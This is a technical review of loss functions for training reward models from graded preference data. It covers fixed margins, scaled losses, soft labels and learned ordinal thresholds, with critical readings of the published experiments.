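The largest gain, 1.6 points, is on the pairs with the clearest difference, where the team considered accuracy most important for improving the chat model. Tripling the margins raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points for any grade and lowered it by 0.7 points on the most similar pairs. Each set of margins improved average accuracy by about half a point. This small effect is uncertain because there is only one figure per setting and no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

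Adding margins also moved the test-set scores from a single broad group towards two extremes, and larger margins made the split sharper. The team warned that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to such a shift in the score distribution and suggested more work on calibrating the reward. The ranking accuracy in the table does not measure this risk.

In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that it kept the Llama 2 training objective but removed the margin term, "as we observe diminishing improvements after data scaling". Lambert gives the same account. Meta's report doesn't claim that margins do harm, and it gives no figures for the remaining benefit.

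A large dataset may make grades less useful. If many comparisons link a response to better and worse ones, the model can learn a good deal about how far apart the scores should be just from which response was preferred in each pair. The mix of grades may have mattered too. During the Llama 2 project, the share of pairs with similar responses rose sharply as the chat model improved, and strong preferences became rarer. A margin of zero leaves the loss on "negligibly better" pairs unchanged, so the margin term affected a smaller share of pairs.

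Meta still used grades for Llama 3. Annotators chose among four levels, and the team trained only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better". This filter amounts to a scaled loss with weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest. It also removes most of the variation that a margin could express, since only the values 3 and 2 would remain. For some prompts, annotators also edited the preferred response to improve it, which produced a ranking of three responses. Such a ranking gives some information about distance without any grade, because the gap between the edited and rejected responses is the sum of the gaps between neighboring responses.

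### The HelpSteer2 comparison

Wang and colleagues compared the margin and scaled losses on the same data. They also tested regression, training a model with squared error to predict the helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, that annotators had given each of the same responses. All the models started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct, and the pairwise losses used 6,766 graded pairs.

The scores are from RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks, each with a better and a worse response. The overall score averages accuracy on ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. For the second column, the team first trained the regression model and then continued training it with the pairwise loss.

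| Training | Directly from Llama 3.1 | Continued from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |

The scaled loss beats the other pairwise losses in both columns. The margin loss ties with the plain loss overall in the first column, but its model scored 4.1 points higher on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning. Regression performed about as well as the best pairwise loss, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the data matters less than using all the information in it, including the strength of preference. Combining regression and pairwise training worked best, probably because the ratings and the comparisons contain different information. When the team converted the old ratings into pairs and used these instead of the new comparisons, continued training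 reached only 92.9.

They explain the margin loss's weaker result with a table of loss values. If the model puts A one point ahead and the annotator thinks A is much better, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They suggest that such a high loss on a correct prediction could make the model move away from it. But the slope of the margin loss on this pair is −0.88, which pushes the model to widen A's lead, and the slope of the scaled loss is similar, at −0.81. Any harm would have to come indirectly, from changes that help this pair at the expense of others. The slopes differ more when the model wrongly puts B three points ahead, at −1.00 for the margin loss and −2.86 for the scaled loss.

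Scaling may also make training more robust to labelling errors. Annotators are more likely to pick the wrong winner when the two responses are close, and the scaled loss gives those pairs the least weight. But it also triples the influence of any mistake labelled "much better", so the advantage depends on how rare such mistakes are.

The differences in the table are small compared with other sources of variation. For each loss, the team tried three learning rates and chose among up to four saved versions of each model by their RewardBench score, so they selected the models on the same benchmark they used to compare them. With 2,985 tasks and an accuracy near 92%, sampling error alone is about half a point. Removing 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark lowered the best scaled model's score from 93.7 to 93.3. Keeping the pairs with strong annotator disagreement lowered it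 from 93.7 to 92.7, as large a drop as switching from the scaled loss to the plain one.

### Soft labels from rating differences

The soft labels in the first table are one arbitrary number per grade. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, calculate them from the difference s between two ratings:

q = σ(γs)

Here γ controls how quickly the soft label approaches 1 as the difference in ratings grows. The loss on a single pair is lowest when the gap is γs, so the rating difference sets a target for the gap. A margin inside the logistic loss does not set such a target. The team trained its reward models with γ = 0.5 and GPT-4's ratings from 1 to 10. Ratings of 10 and 7 give a target gap of 1.5 and a soft label of 0.82. Ratings of 10 and 1 give a target gap of 4.5 and a soft label of 0.989.

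These targets are consistent with each other. If every response scored half its rating, each pair would have exactly its target gap. The method is therefore close to regression on the ratings, apart from a free constant for each prompt. Fixed targets for strength labels do not guarantee this consistency. If A is slightly better than B, and B is slightly better than C, the table's targets add up to a gap of 2.2 between A and C. But if an annotator labels A "better" than C, the target for that pair is 1.73, and no scores can meet all three targets.

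Replacing certain labels with soft ones on the GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback raised the average RewardBench score from 63.6 to 65.7 for a two-billion-parameter reward model and from 73.3 to 74.6 for a seven-billion-parameter one. The larger model improved by 5.3 points on hard chat but lost 6.1 on reasoning.

In a second test, each reward model chose the best of several responses to questions from MT-bench, and GPT-4 rated the chosen answers out of 10. Soft labels were ahead with 256 candidates, by 0.12 points for the smaller model and 0.04 for the larger, but slightly behind for both models with 16. Kim and colleagues interpret this as resistance to overoptimisation, in which a policy or a search finds responses that score well because of errors in the reward function. This fits, since a larger pool gives more chances to find such errors. But the differences are small, and GPT-4 supplied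 both the training ratings and the test ratings.

Kim and colleagues also applied their soft labels to direct preference optimisation, with the implicit reward in place of the score. The calibration error, which is the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.20 to 0.10 on a set of older preference datasets. One of their examples compares two Reddit comments with 142 and 140 net votes. With γ = 0.3, the setting for their seven-billion-parameter model on these data, this difference gives a soft label of 0.65. The model trained on soft labels was 69% confident in the first comment, while the model trained on labels that treat each preference as certain was 96% confident.

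The same experiments tested two simpler alternatives on a seven-billion-parameter model. One softened every label by the same amount, 0.1 or 0.2, and the other filtered out pairs with small rating differences, much as Meta did for Llama 3. On UltraFeedback, soft labels scored 7.53 on MT-bench, compared with 7.40 for labels treated as certain, 7.12 for uniform softening, and 6.93 to 7.07 for filtering. On the Reddit data, filtering raised the score from 6.49 to as much as 7.08, and soft labels reached 7.23. Filtering may help when small differences are mostly noise, as with votes, but may waste information when they are meaningful.

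Leaving out the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with no rating difference lowered the score by 0.47 points, more than leaving out 65% of the data did, which is a reason for caution about all these figures. Chance differences between runs are a likely explanation, and they could easily be larger than the 0.13-point lead of soft labels over labels treated as certain. The team also reported the saved version of each model with the highest MT-bench score, which favours lucky results.

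### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

The plain Bradley–Terry loss remains the usual choice for pairwise data. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward modelling, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* presents it as the standard framework. Individual projects use it too, such as *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), which applies it to models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters that judge how well a tutor responds to a pupil's mistake. Lambert writes that most developers reduce grades to "chosen" and "rejected", and that using preference strength has improved some models but has not become standard practice.

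*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists a margin inside the logistic loss as a common extension, but with one constant m for every pair. A constant margin doesn't show which preferences were strong. It keeps all pairs in training for longer and inflates the probabilities in the same way as a graded one. Apple's 2025 report describes a preference loss similar to the one for its previous models, which suggests that the company still uses soft labels, though the description doesn't mention them. Apple adds grades for individual responses as a regulariser, so the model also learns from absolute judgements.

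Recent comparisons give developers no clear reason to switch to any one graded loss. Afsharrad and colleagues tested three losses that use fixed numbers (margin, scaled and soft-label) against learned thresholds on three language models and two datasets. Each of the three beat the other two in at least one of the six RewardBench comparisons.

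## Learning thresholds between grades, equal or unequal in the two directions

Ordinal regression, a statistical method for labels that have an order but no fixed spacing, lets a developer estimate the distances between grades from the data instead of fixing them in advance. Afsharrad and colleagues use it to learn a reward function together with thresholds that divide the range of possible score gaps into one interval per grade. The thresholds can be equal in the two directions, so that either response needs the same lead to earn a given grade, or the method can learn them separately for each direction.

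### Grades as intervals on the gap

Separate thresholds need a gap that keeps track of which response came first:

g = r(x, first response) − r(x, second response)

This equals Δ if the annotator preferred the first response and −Δ if the annotator preferred the second. The model assumes that annotators perceive g with some random error and report the grade whose interval contains the perceived value. Seven grades need six thresholds:

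ζ₋₃ < ζ₋₂ < ζ₋₁ < ζ₁ < ζ₂ < ζ₃

A perceived gap between ζ₋₁ and ζ₁ gives grade 0, one between ζ₁ and ζ₂ gives +1, and one above ζ₃ gives +3. If the error follows a logistic distribution with scale 1, a grade whose interval runs from a to b has the probability

P(grade) = σ(b − g) − σ(a − g)

For the highest grade, b is plus infinity and the first term becomes 1; for the lowest, a is minus infinity and the second term becomes 0. A single threshold at zero gives two grades, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

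Suppose the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±2.5, and the first response leads by 1.0. "Slightly better" then has probability σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) = 0.6225 − 0.3775 = 0.245. The likelihood loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the grade the annotator gave. The table shows this loss for every grade at a lead of 1.0. A negative slope means training increases the first response's lead.

| Grade | Interval | Probability | Likelihood loss | Slope |
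|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | above 2.5 | 0.182 | 1.70 | −0.82 |
| +2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.195 | 1.63 | −0.44 |
| +1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.245 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.195 | 1.63 | 0.44 |
| −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 0.107 | 2.24 | 0.74 |
| −2 | −2.5 to −1.5 | 0.047 | 3.07 | 0.89 |
| −3 | below −2.5 | 0.029 | 3.53 | 0.97 |

The slope is 1 − σ(a − g) − σ(b − g), which is zero when g is halfway between the two thresholds. Training on a pair graded "slightly better" therefore moves the gap toward 1.0, whether it starts smaller or larger, so the lower threshold works like a margin and the upper one like a cap. Training on a pair with grade 0 would pull the two scores together, but Wang and colleagues left these pairs out.

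The strongest grade has no cap, so its loss simplifies to −log σ(g − ζ₃). This is the margin loss from Llama 2 with a learned margin, here 2.5. The ordinal loss therefore differs from a fixed-margin loss mainly on the weaker grades, where a fixed margin would keep pushing the gap up without limit.

Intervals are also easier to reconcile than single targets. With soft labels, two "slightly better" steps added up to 2.2, but a direct judgement of "better" had a target of 1.73. With the thresholds above, all three pairs fall inside their intervals if the gaps are 1.0, 1.0 and 2.0. Even a direct judgement of "much better" would fit, with gaps of 1.4, 1.4 and 2.8.

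### The all-threshold loss

The margin-based alternative does not calculate a probability for each grade. It checks the gap against every threshold and penalises each one separately:

Σ log(1 + exp(−t(g − ζ))), summed over the six thresholds ζ

where t is +1 for thresholds below the grade's interval and −1 for thresholds above it. For a pair graded +1, the gap should be above −2.5, −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 and below 1.5 and 2.5. At g = 1.0, it is on the right side of all six, and the loss is 1.46. If the annotator had chosen +3, two thresholds would be on the wrong side and the loss would be 3.46. For −3 it would be 9.46.

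The definition by intervals matters because the formulas that Afsharrad and colleagues print seem to disagree. Their probability formula puts grade +1 between ζ₁ and ζ₂, as above. Their all-threshold formula requires the gap to exceed only the thresholds numbered below the grade, which puts +1 between ζ₋₁ and ζ₁. Grades 0 and +1 would then have the same loss, and +3 would have an upper limit. The formula is correct for the negative grades. This may be only a misprint, but if the code follows the printed formula, the error put the all-threshold loss at a disadvantage to the likelihood loss in their experiments.

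Rennie and Srebro (2005), in *Loss Functions for Preference Levels*, studied this loss for predicting film ratings, where each film has its own label. A prediction that is off by k grades is on the wrong side of k thresholds. With a hinge penalty, max(0, 1 − t(g − ζ)), each of these thresholds adds at least 1, so the total loss is at least the error in grades. On the MovieLens ratings, the all-threshold loss had a lower mean absolute error than a loss that penalises only the two thresholds next to the correct interval, and than one that treats the ratings as unrelated classes (p < 10⁻¹⁶). Its advantage in the share of ratings predicted exactly was less clear (p < 0.14). Ordinary least squares did much worse on both measures.

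The two losses also combine conflicting judgements differently. The slope of the all-threshold loss is the number of thresholds above the annotator's grade minus the sum of σ(ζ − g) over all thresholds. The average slope over several annotators therefore depends on their grades only through the mean. The slope of the likelihood loss stays between −1 and 1, which limits the influence of an extreme grade. In the earlier example, seven annotators call A slightly better and three call B much better, so their mean grade is −0.2. The all-threshold loss puts B ahead by 0.22, while the likelihood loss puts A ahead by 0.10.

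Rennie and Srebro also suggest learning separate thresholds for each user, because people use rating scales differently. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn one set of thresholds for everyone. Separate thresholds would suit HelpSteer3, in which annotators from different vendors favoured different grades. Learning them would require each annotator's own grades, because averaging removes the differences between annotators.

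### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Once every training pair lies in its correct interval, scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor keeps reducing the loss. In the example, doubling the gap and thresholds raises the probability of "slightly better" from 0.245 to 0.462, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.987.

Afsharrad and colleagues add λ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the loss, so multiplying the thresholds by ten makes the penalty a hundred times larger. The scores need no separate penalty if the data contain enough intermediate grades, because the score gap on a pair with such a grade has to stay between two thresholds. Pairs with the strongest grade do not limit the scores this way.

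With λ = 0, both the thresholds and the scores of a Llama model kept growing throughout training on HelpSteer3. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled within the first 100,000 steps. With λ = 0.1, they moved in jumps between stable periods, and the team did not use models saved during a jump. The thresholds nearest zero settled before the outer ones. In the runs with λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, held-out preferred responses ended with scores of about 0 to 2, and dispreferred ones with scores of about −1 to −2.

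The thresholds cannot cross during training, because each one equals the previous threshold plus an exponential, which is always positive. In the symmetric version, the method learns only the three positive thresholds and mirrors them.

Learning the thresholds removes the need to choose a margin for each grade, but some tuning is still needed. The best λ lay between 0.1 and 5 and depended on the model and dataset. The thresholds also needed their own learning rate, 1,000 times that of the language model. Because the penalty pulls every threshold towards zero, the learned distances reflect λ as well as the annotators' judgements.

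### Uneven margins between classes

The use of different margins for two kinds of example comes from classification, where one class is often much rarer than the other. Li, Zaragoza and colleagues (2002), in *The Perceptron Algorithm with Uneven Margins*, gave a simple classifier one margin for positive examples and another for negative ones. *Paum.java*, which implements their algorithm in the text-processing toolkit GATE, sets the positive margin to 5 by default.

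A Microsoft patent from the same period, *Large Margin Perceptrons for Document Categorization* (Zaragoza and Herbrich, 2006), uses the phrase "asymmetric margin" with this meaning. It describes a program that sorts documents by relevance, making repeated passes through the training documents. If a relevant document scores no more than its margin τ₊, the program adds the document's features to the weights. If a non-relevant document scores −τ₋ or higher, the program subtracts them. A larger τ₊ keeps the decision boundary farther from the few relevant documents in the training set. The loss in *An Asymmetric Contrastive Loss for Handling Imbalanced Datasets*, used for image labels and similar tasks, is asymmetric for the same reason. Most labels don't apply to any given example, so their terms would otherwise dominate the total.

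Li and Shawe-Taylor (2003), in *The SVM With Uneven Margins And Chinese Document Categorisation*, worked out what uneven margins do to a support vector machine. They require a score of at least 1 for relevant documents and at most −τ for the rest, with slack as usual. If the cost of slack is adjusted to match, the solution is the ordinary SVM's score, rescaled and shifted:

new score = ((1 + τ)/2) × old score + (1 − τ)/2

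With τ = 0.1, for example, the program multiplies the old score by 0.55 and adds 0.45. A document that scored −0.5 now scores 0.175 and counts as relevant. This shifts the classifier's threshold but does not change the ranking of the documents.

That shift made a large difference for rare categories of Reuters news. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of relevant documents found with the share of selected documents that are relevant.

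| Method | All 90 categories | 10 largest | 30 smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.401 | 0.850 | 0 |
| Higher cost for errors on relevant documents | 0.436 | 0.862 | 0 |
| Boundary moved after training | 0.644 | 0.874 | 0.462 |
| Uneven margins | 0.650 | 0.872 | 0.484 |

Moving the boundary after training worked almost as well as uneven margins, as expected from the formula. Li and Shawe-Taylor chose the boundary by cross-validation, but set τ to 0.1 for categories with fewer than five relevant training documents. This may explain why uneven margins still did better in the smallest categories.

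### Swapping the two responses

A document's relevance does not depend on the order of the files, but the sign of a comparison's grade depends on which response is listed first. Swapping the two responses changes the score gap g to −g and a grade of +2 to −2, while the preference stays the same. A shift of the boundary also has no natural role, because a constant added to every score cancels in the gap.

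In the earlier example, the margin was 0.4 when the first response won and 0.8 when the second won, so a lead of 0.5 was enough for a winner in first position but 0.3 short for one in second. If the order is random, the hinge loss averages 0.15 for every pair with that lead, whichever response is better. Having two margins then gives neither response an advantage and only adds noise to training.

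With a fixed order, unequal margins do favour one response. Suppose that A always comes first, annotators are evenly split between A and B, and the logistic loss uses the same two margins. The loss is lowest when B scores 0.2 higher than A, because the larger margin applies when B is preferred. A scores lower than B until about 53.5% of annotators prefer A. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Classification with Label-Dependent Costs* raises the same concern about classification and notes that earlier work on uneven margins had not examined whether such losses still favour the more likely class.

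Whether B's lead is a mistake depends on the annotators. If they really call the first response better at a lead of 0.4 but the second better only at 0.8, they give the first response a head start. An even split then means that B is the better response, and the unequal thresholds correct for the bias. Each pair of thresholds can be written as a half-width and a shift:

half-width = (ζₖ − ζ₋ₖ)/2, shift = (ζₖ + ζ₋ₖ)/2

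Thresholds of 0.4 and −0.8 have a half-width of 0.6 and a shift of −0.2. The half-width measures how large a difference the annotators need before they use the grade, and the shift measures the effect of position. If position has no effect, every shift should be zero.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their model. Suppose that, for every g, grade +3 is as likely at a gap of g as grade −3 is at a gap of −g. Then σ(g − ζ₃) = σ(g + ζ₋₃), so ζ₋₃ = −ζ₃. The same argument works for the other grades.

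Their reasons for allowing unequal thresholds are less convincing. They cite loss aversion (the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain) and annotators' caution about strong endorsements. But in a comparison, calling the first response much better also means calling the second much worse, so an annotator who avoids extreme judgements would use both +3 and −3 less often. This would move both outer thresholds away from zero by the same amount.

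Loss aversion can produce a shift only if one position has a special role. For example, if the first response always came from the chatbot a company already uses, annotators might treat it as the standard and react more strongly when the new chatbot's response is worse. Framing could also matter if the scale described only the first response, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Afsharrad and colleagues describe the grades this way, but the HelpSteer2 annotators could call either response "better".

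Reading order is a more plausible cause of unequal thresholds in HelpSteer2, where annotators chose the second response somewhat more often than the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score advantage of about 0.13 for the second response would produce that split between two equally good responses. But if stronger models wrote more of the second responses, the scores should reflect the difference, and a shift in the thresholds could hide some of it. Randomising the order during data collection separates the two explanations. Training on every pair in both orders, with the grade reversed for the swapped copy, removes any benefit from learning a shift.

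### Six losses on two datasets

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1, Mistral and Zephyr, each with seven or eight billion parameters, using HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They compared six losses: the three with fixed numbers, the likelihood loss with equal and with unequal thresholds, and the all-threshold loss with unequal thresholds. They tested on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which uses subtle differences in content and variations in style to make the choice harder. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

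| Benchmark | Data | Model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Likelihood, equal | Likelihood, unequal | All-threshold, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | Llama | 80.2 | 75.7 | 72.2 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 82.0 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 74.9 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 77.9 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 76.8 | 78.1 | 80.7 | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
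| RewardBench | HelpSteer3 | Llama | 77.1 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.7 | 76.5 | 76.4 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 72.7 | 75.6 | 69.9 | 74.9 | 70.4 | 68.7 |
| RewardBench | HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 70.7 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer2 | Llama | 65.7 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 65.1 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer2 | Mistral | 60.7 | 63.0 | 53.5 | 64.7 | 58.0 | 60.1 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer2 | Zephyr | 62.5 | 60.5 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 57.3 | 61.4 |
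| RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 | Llama | 65.0 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 66.6 | 64.8 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 | Mistral | 62.0 | 58.4 | 58.3 | 60.1 | 60.8 | 56.5 |
| RM-Bench | HelpSteer3 | Zephyr | 60.9 | 60.7 | 58.7 | 61.5 | 56.3 | 55.3 |

The likelihood loss with equal thresholds is best in seven of the 12 rows, and a loss with fixed numbers is best in four. Fixed margins are best in one of those four, Mistral with HelpSteer3 on RM-Bench, where they lead equal thresholds by 1.9 points. Averaged over the six RewardBench rows, equal thresholds lead the scaled loss, the best of the fixed-number losses, by 1.8 points. Averaged over the RM-Bench rows, they lead fixed margins, the best of the fixed-number losses on that benchmark, by 1.0 point.

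These leads are small for an experiment with one random seed, and the comparison may not have been fair. The team's HelpSteer2 training set had 8,677 pairs, compared with the 6,766 that Wang and colleagues used after removing pairs graded zero, so it evidently included those pairs. The ordinal losses can learn from them, while a scaled loss would give them zero weight, so some of the gain may come from the additional data. All the models also trained for up to eight passes, although the developers of the margin and scaled losses had stopped after one to avoid overfitting. Choosing the saved version with the best validation accuracy would have limited the overfitting.

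With the likelihood loss, equal thresholds beat unequal ones in 10 of the 12 rows, by an average of about 3.5 points. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that human preferences are symmetric. But the unequal version includes the equal one as a special case and adds only three parameters to a model with billions, so overfitting is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Difficulty in training the thresholds seems a more likely cause. The learned thresholds would be better evidence about the annotators than benchmark accuracy is, but the team plots them only for the symmetric version.

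The team also concludes that the all-threshold loss generally does worse than the likelihood loss. But they tested it only with unequal thresholds, so it differs from the best likelihood model in both loss and symmetry. When both losses use unequal thresholds, the all-threshold loss does better in all six HelpSteer2 rows and worse in all six HelpSteer3 rows. These results don't show how it would perform with equal thresholds.

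### Noise in the grades

The team then changed some of the HelpSteer2 grades and retrained Llama using the likelihood loss with equal thresholds. In one test they moved grades one step up or down at random, and in the other they replaced grades with random ones. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy in percent. With the original grades it was 84.3%.

| Share of grades changed | Moved one step | Replaced at random |
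|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving a grade by one step never reverses a preference. "Slightly better" becomes either "better" or 0, so the data still contain most of the information that a ranking benchmark tests. Each grade moves up or down with equal probability, although Afsharrad and colleagues call this noise systematic and argue that the learned thresholds absorb it. Thresholds could absorb the habit of an annotator who consistently overstates every preference, but the experiment does not test that case.

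The results also give a rough idea of how much accuracy varies by chance. Changing every grade gave a score 3.8 points higher than changing three-quarters of them, even though more noise should not improve the model. Many of the differences between losses in the main results are smaller than 3.8 points.

Random replacement is more harmful because three of the seven possible grades reverse the original preference. When half the grades are random, about 21% of the original preferences are reversed, another 7% become zeros, and accuracy falls by 8.6 points. The model still learns a good deal, but the team did not train any other losses on the altered grades, so the test does not show that learned thresholds make training more robust.

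### How large the errors are

Counting misordered pairs doesn't measure how wrong the scores are, so Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how much higher the dispreferred response scored in each error on RewardBench. They compared a Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 using the likelihood loss and equal thresholds with one trained using the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't use grades.

| Loss | Errors | Mean size of an error | Largest error |
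|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 433 | 3.83 | about 20 |
| Likelihood, equal thresholds | 282 | 0.50 | about 2.5 |

The team concludes that the ordinal model makes mistakes mainly on ambiguous pairs and with little confidence. But the two models' scores are in different units. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small, while nothing comparable limits the Bradley–Terry scores. Dividing all the Bradley–Terry scores by 7.6 would reduce the mean error to 0.50 and the largest to about 2.6 without changing the order of any pair. The raw sizes of the errors therefore don't show that the ordinal model is better calibrated. Testing that would require comparing the errors with the spread of each model's gaps, or with the probabilities that each model assigns. Smaller scores may still make reinforcement learning more stable, but a developer can get them by rescaling.

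The number of errors doesn't depend on the units, and it fell by 35%. But the error count is hard to reconcile with the main results. On RewardBench's 2,985 tasks, 282 errors would mean an accuracy of 90.6%. In the main results, the same method averaged 84.3%, with 94.1% on ordinary chat and at most 89.7% in the other three categories. The two analyses may have used different saved models or different sets of tasks.

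### Predicting the grade itself

A model with thresholds can also predict the grade, which a ranking benchmark does not test. Afsharrad and colleagues report that Llama with equal thresholds predicted the exact grade for about 55% of the HelpSteer3 validation set but only 29.7% of 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2. Its predictions were within one grade for about 85% of the HelpSteer3 set and 72.5% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

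Sampling error on 448 pairs is about two percentage points, too small to explain the difference. HelpSteer3 is several times larger, which probably helps, and the mix of grades may make one dataset easier to predict. The HelpSteer2 model had also overfitted, with 60.2% of grades exactly right on its training pairs. If 22% of the test pairs have grade 0, as in HelpSteer2 overall, always predicting 0 would be 22% accurate, so an accuracy of 29.7% is a modest improvement.

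The HelpSteer2 test was part of an experiment on whether thresholds have to be learned during training. The team froze models trained with the three fixed-number losses, then fitted thresholds to the models' gaps.

| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade | Mean error in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Margin, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
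| Soft label, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Likelihood, thresholds learned together | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

Learning everything together clearly beat the alternatives, which did surprisingly badly. Of these, only the margin model did better than picking one of the seven grades at random, which would be right 14.3% of the time. One likely reason is that the team fitted the thresholds on the same pairs used to train the reward models. After five passes, a model's gaps can be much cleaner on those pairs than on new ones, so the thresholds don't carry over. Fitting them on held-out pairs would have been a fairer test.

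The procedure as described may have another problem, because it calculates each gap as the preferred response's score minus the dispreferred one's but uses grades from −3 to +3. If the code does the same, a strong preference for the second response has a large positive gap but a grade of −3, so no set of ordered thresholds can fit both directions.

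## Estimating margins when only the direction was labelled

Most preference datasets record which response won, but not by how much. Margins can be based on human grades, but annotators must supply those grades, and Afsharrad and colleagues object that the usual margins lack any model of how people grade. INF-ORM's developers asked another language model for the missing grades. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead derives them from quality labels on single responses, according to whether the two responses are at the same, adjacent or opposite levels. Other methods, such as *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), calculate a margin for each pair. *Act-Adaptive Margin* argues that a model that ignores the distance between responses can overfit, especially on noisy data.

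Four published methods use the loss −log σ(Δ − m) but get m from different sources. Some assign a larger margin to pairs that are hard for the model, while others assign a smaller one.

### A floor set by the current batch

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, take the margin from the batch, the group of pairs that the algorithm processes in one step. For B pairs, the margin is the average gap:

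m = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_B)/B

A pair below the batch average gets the loss −log σ(Δ − m), while a pair at or above it keeps the plain loss. The method needs no extra labels, and the only additional calculation is one average per batch.

Suppose a batch has gaps of 2.5, 1.2, 0.5 and −1.0, which average 0.8.

| Gap | Margin | Plain loss | New loss | Plain slope | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | none | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
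| 1.2 | none | 0.26 | 0.26 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.85 | −0.38 | −0.57 |
| −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.31 | 1.95 | −0.73 | −0.86 |

The pair with a gap of 0.5 gains the most influence, as its share of the total slope rises from 27% to 33%. The misordered pair's share falls from 52% to 49% because its slope was already close to the maximum. Qin and colleagues expect margins to help the model filter out wrong and ambiguous labels. But as long as the average is positive, this loss never reduces the slope on a pair whose label is suspect.

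The floor also rises with the scores. If all four gaps were ten times as large, the average would be 8, and the pair with a gap of 5 would have a slope of −0.95, compared with −0.007 under the plain loss. Every pair with a below-average gap has at least half the maximum slope, however large the gap is, so nothing in the loss stops the scores from growing. The team trained for a single pass over the data, which limits this growth.

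An implementation has to treat the average as a constant when it calculates gradients, which the published formulas don't specify. Otherwise, training could also lower the loss by lowering the average. In the example, the slope on the pair with a gap of 2.5 would become +0.28, so training would shrink that gap even though the pair is already ranked correctly.

Qin and colleagues tested the method on five models, from 410 million to seven billion parameters, and six preference datasets. Accuracy rose in all 30 comparisons, by one percentage point on average. The largest gain was 6.3 points, for the smallest model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, while the seven-billion-parameter model gained only 0.4 points on average. Such consistent gains are unlikely to be chance, but the team did not train a model with a constant margin, so it is unclear whether the batch average matters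 or whether any margin would have helped. In a separate experiment, the team used GPT-4's grades of the pairs as margins, which raised accuracy on the Anthropic test set from 60.8% to 61.7%.

### Preference strength from ten reward models

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024; not the HelpSteer2 team) take margins from other reward models. They train ten models on the same comparisons in different random orders, calculate each pair's gap under every model, and use the mean gap as the pair's preference strength, m. They then train the final reward model with m as the margin. The printed formula subtracts m outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant with no effect on training, so they presumably meant −log σ(Δ − m).

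This method takes the most computing time of the four. The team trained ten seven-billion-parameter models on about 150,000 comparisons before training the one they wanted.

The strengths vary widely. A pair in which the annotator preferred a refusal to reveal a singer's home address over a reply that gave one had a strength of 9.16. Two similar replies to a request for a running routine had a strength of 0.003. A pair of answers about studying for a test had a strength of −5.86 because the ten models scored the rejected response clearly higher than the preferred one. With this margin, the loss has a slope of only −0.003 when the new model scores both responses equally, compared with −0.5 for the plain loss. A margin this negative therefore gives the label almost no effect on training, at least until the new model also starts to score the rejected response higher.

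About a quarter of the training pairs had negative strengths. To find out whether their labels were wrong, the team had GPT-4 relabel the held-out pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strengths, 54.4% of pairs with strengths near zero and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strengths. The team also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data, grouped by strength. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and reversing the labels in those tenths improved the models. Ensemble strength is therefore useful for detecting bad labels, whether or not it is useful as a margin.

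On the strongest tenth of the pairs, a margin alone helped only slightly. Wang and colleagues explain that the gaps on these pairs were already large. The training loss fell quickly towards zero while the validation loss rose, which they interpret as the model learning superficial patterns. Soft labels kept the training loss from vanishing and improved the results, and combining them with margins worked best.

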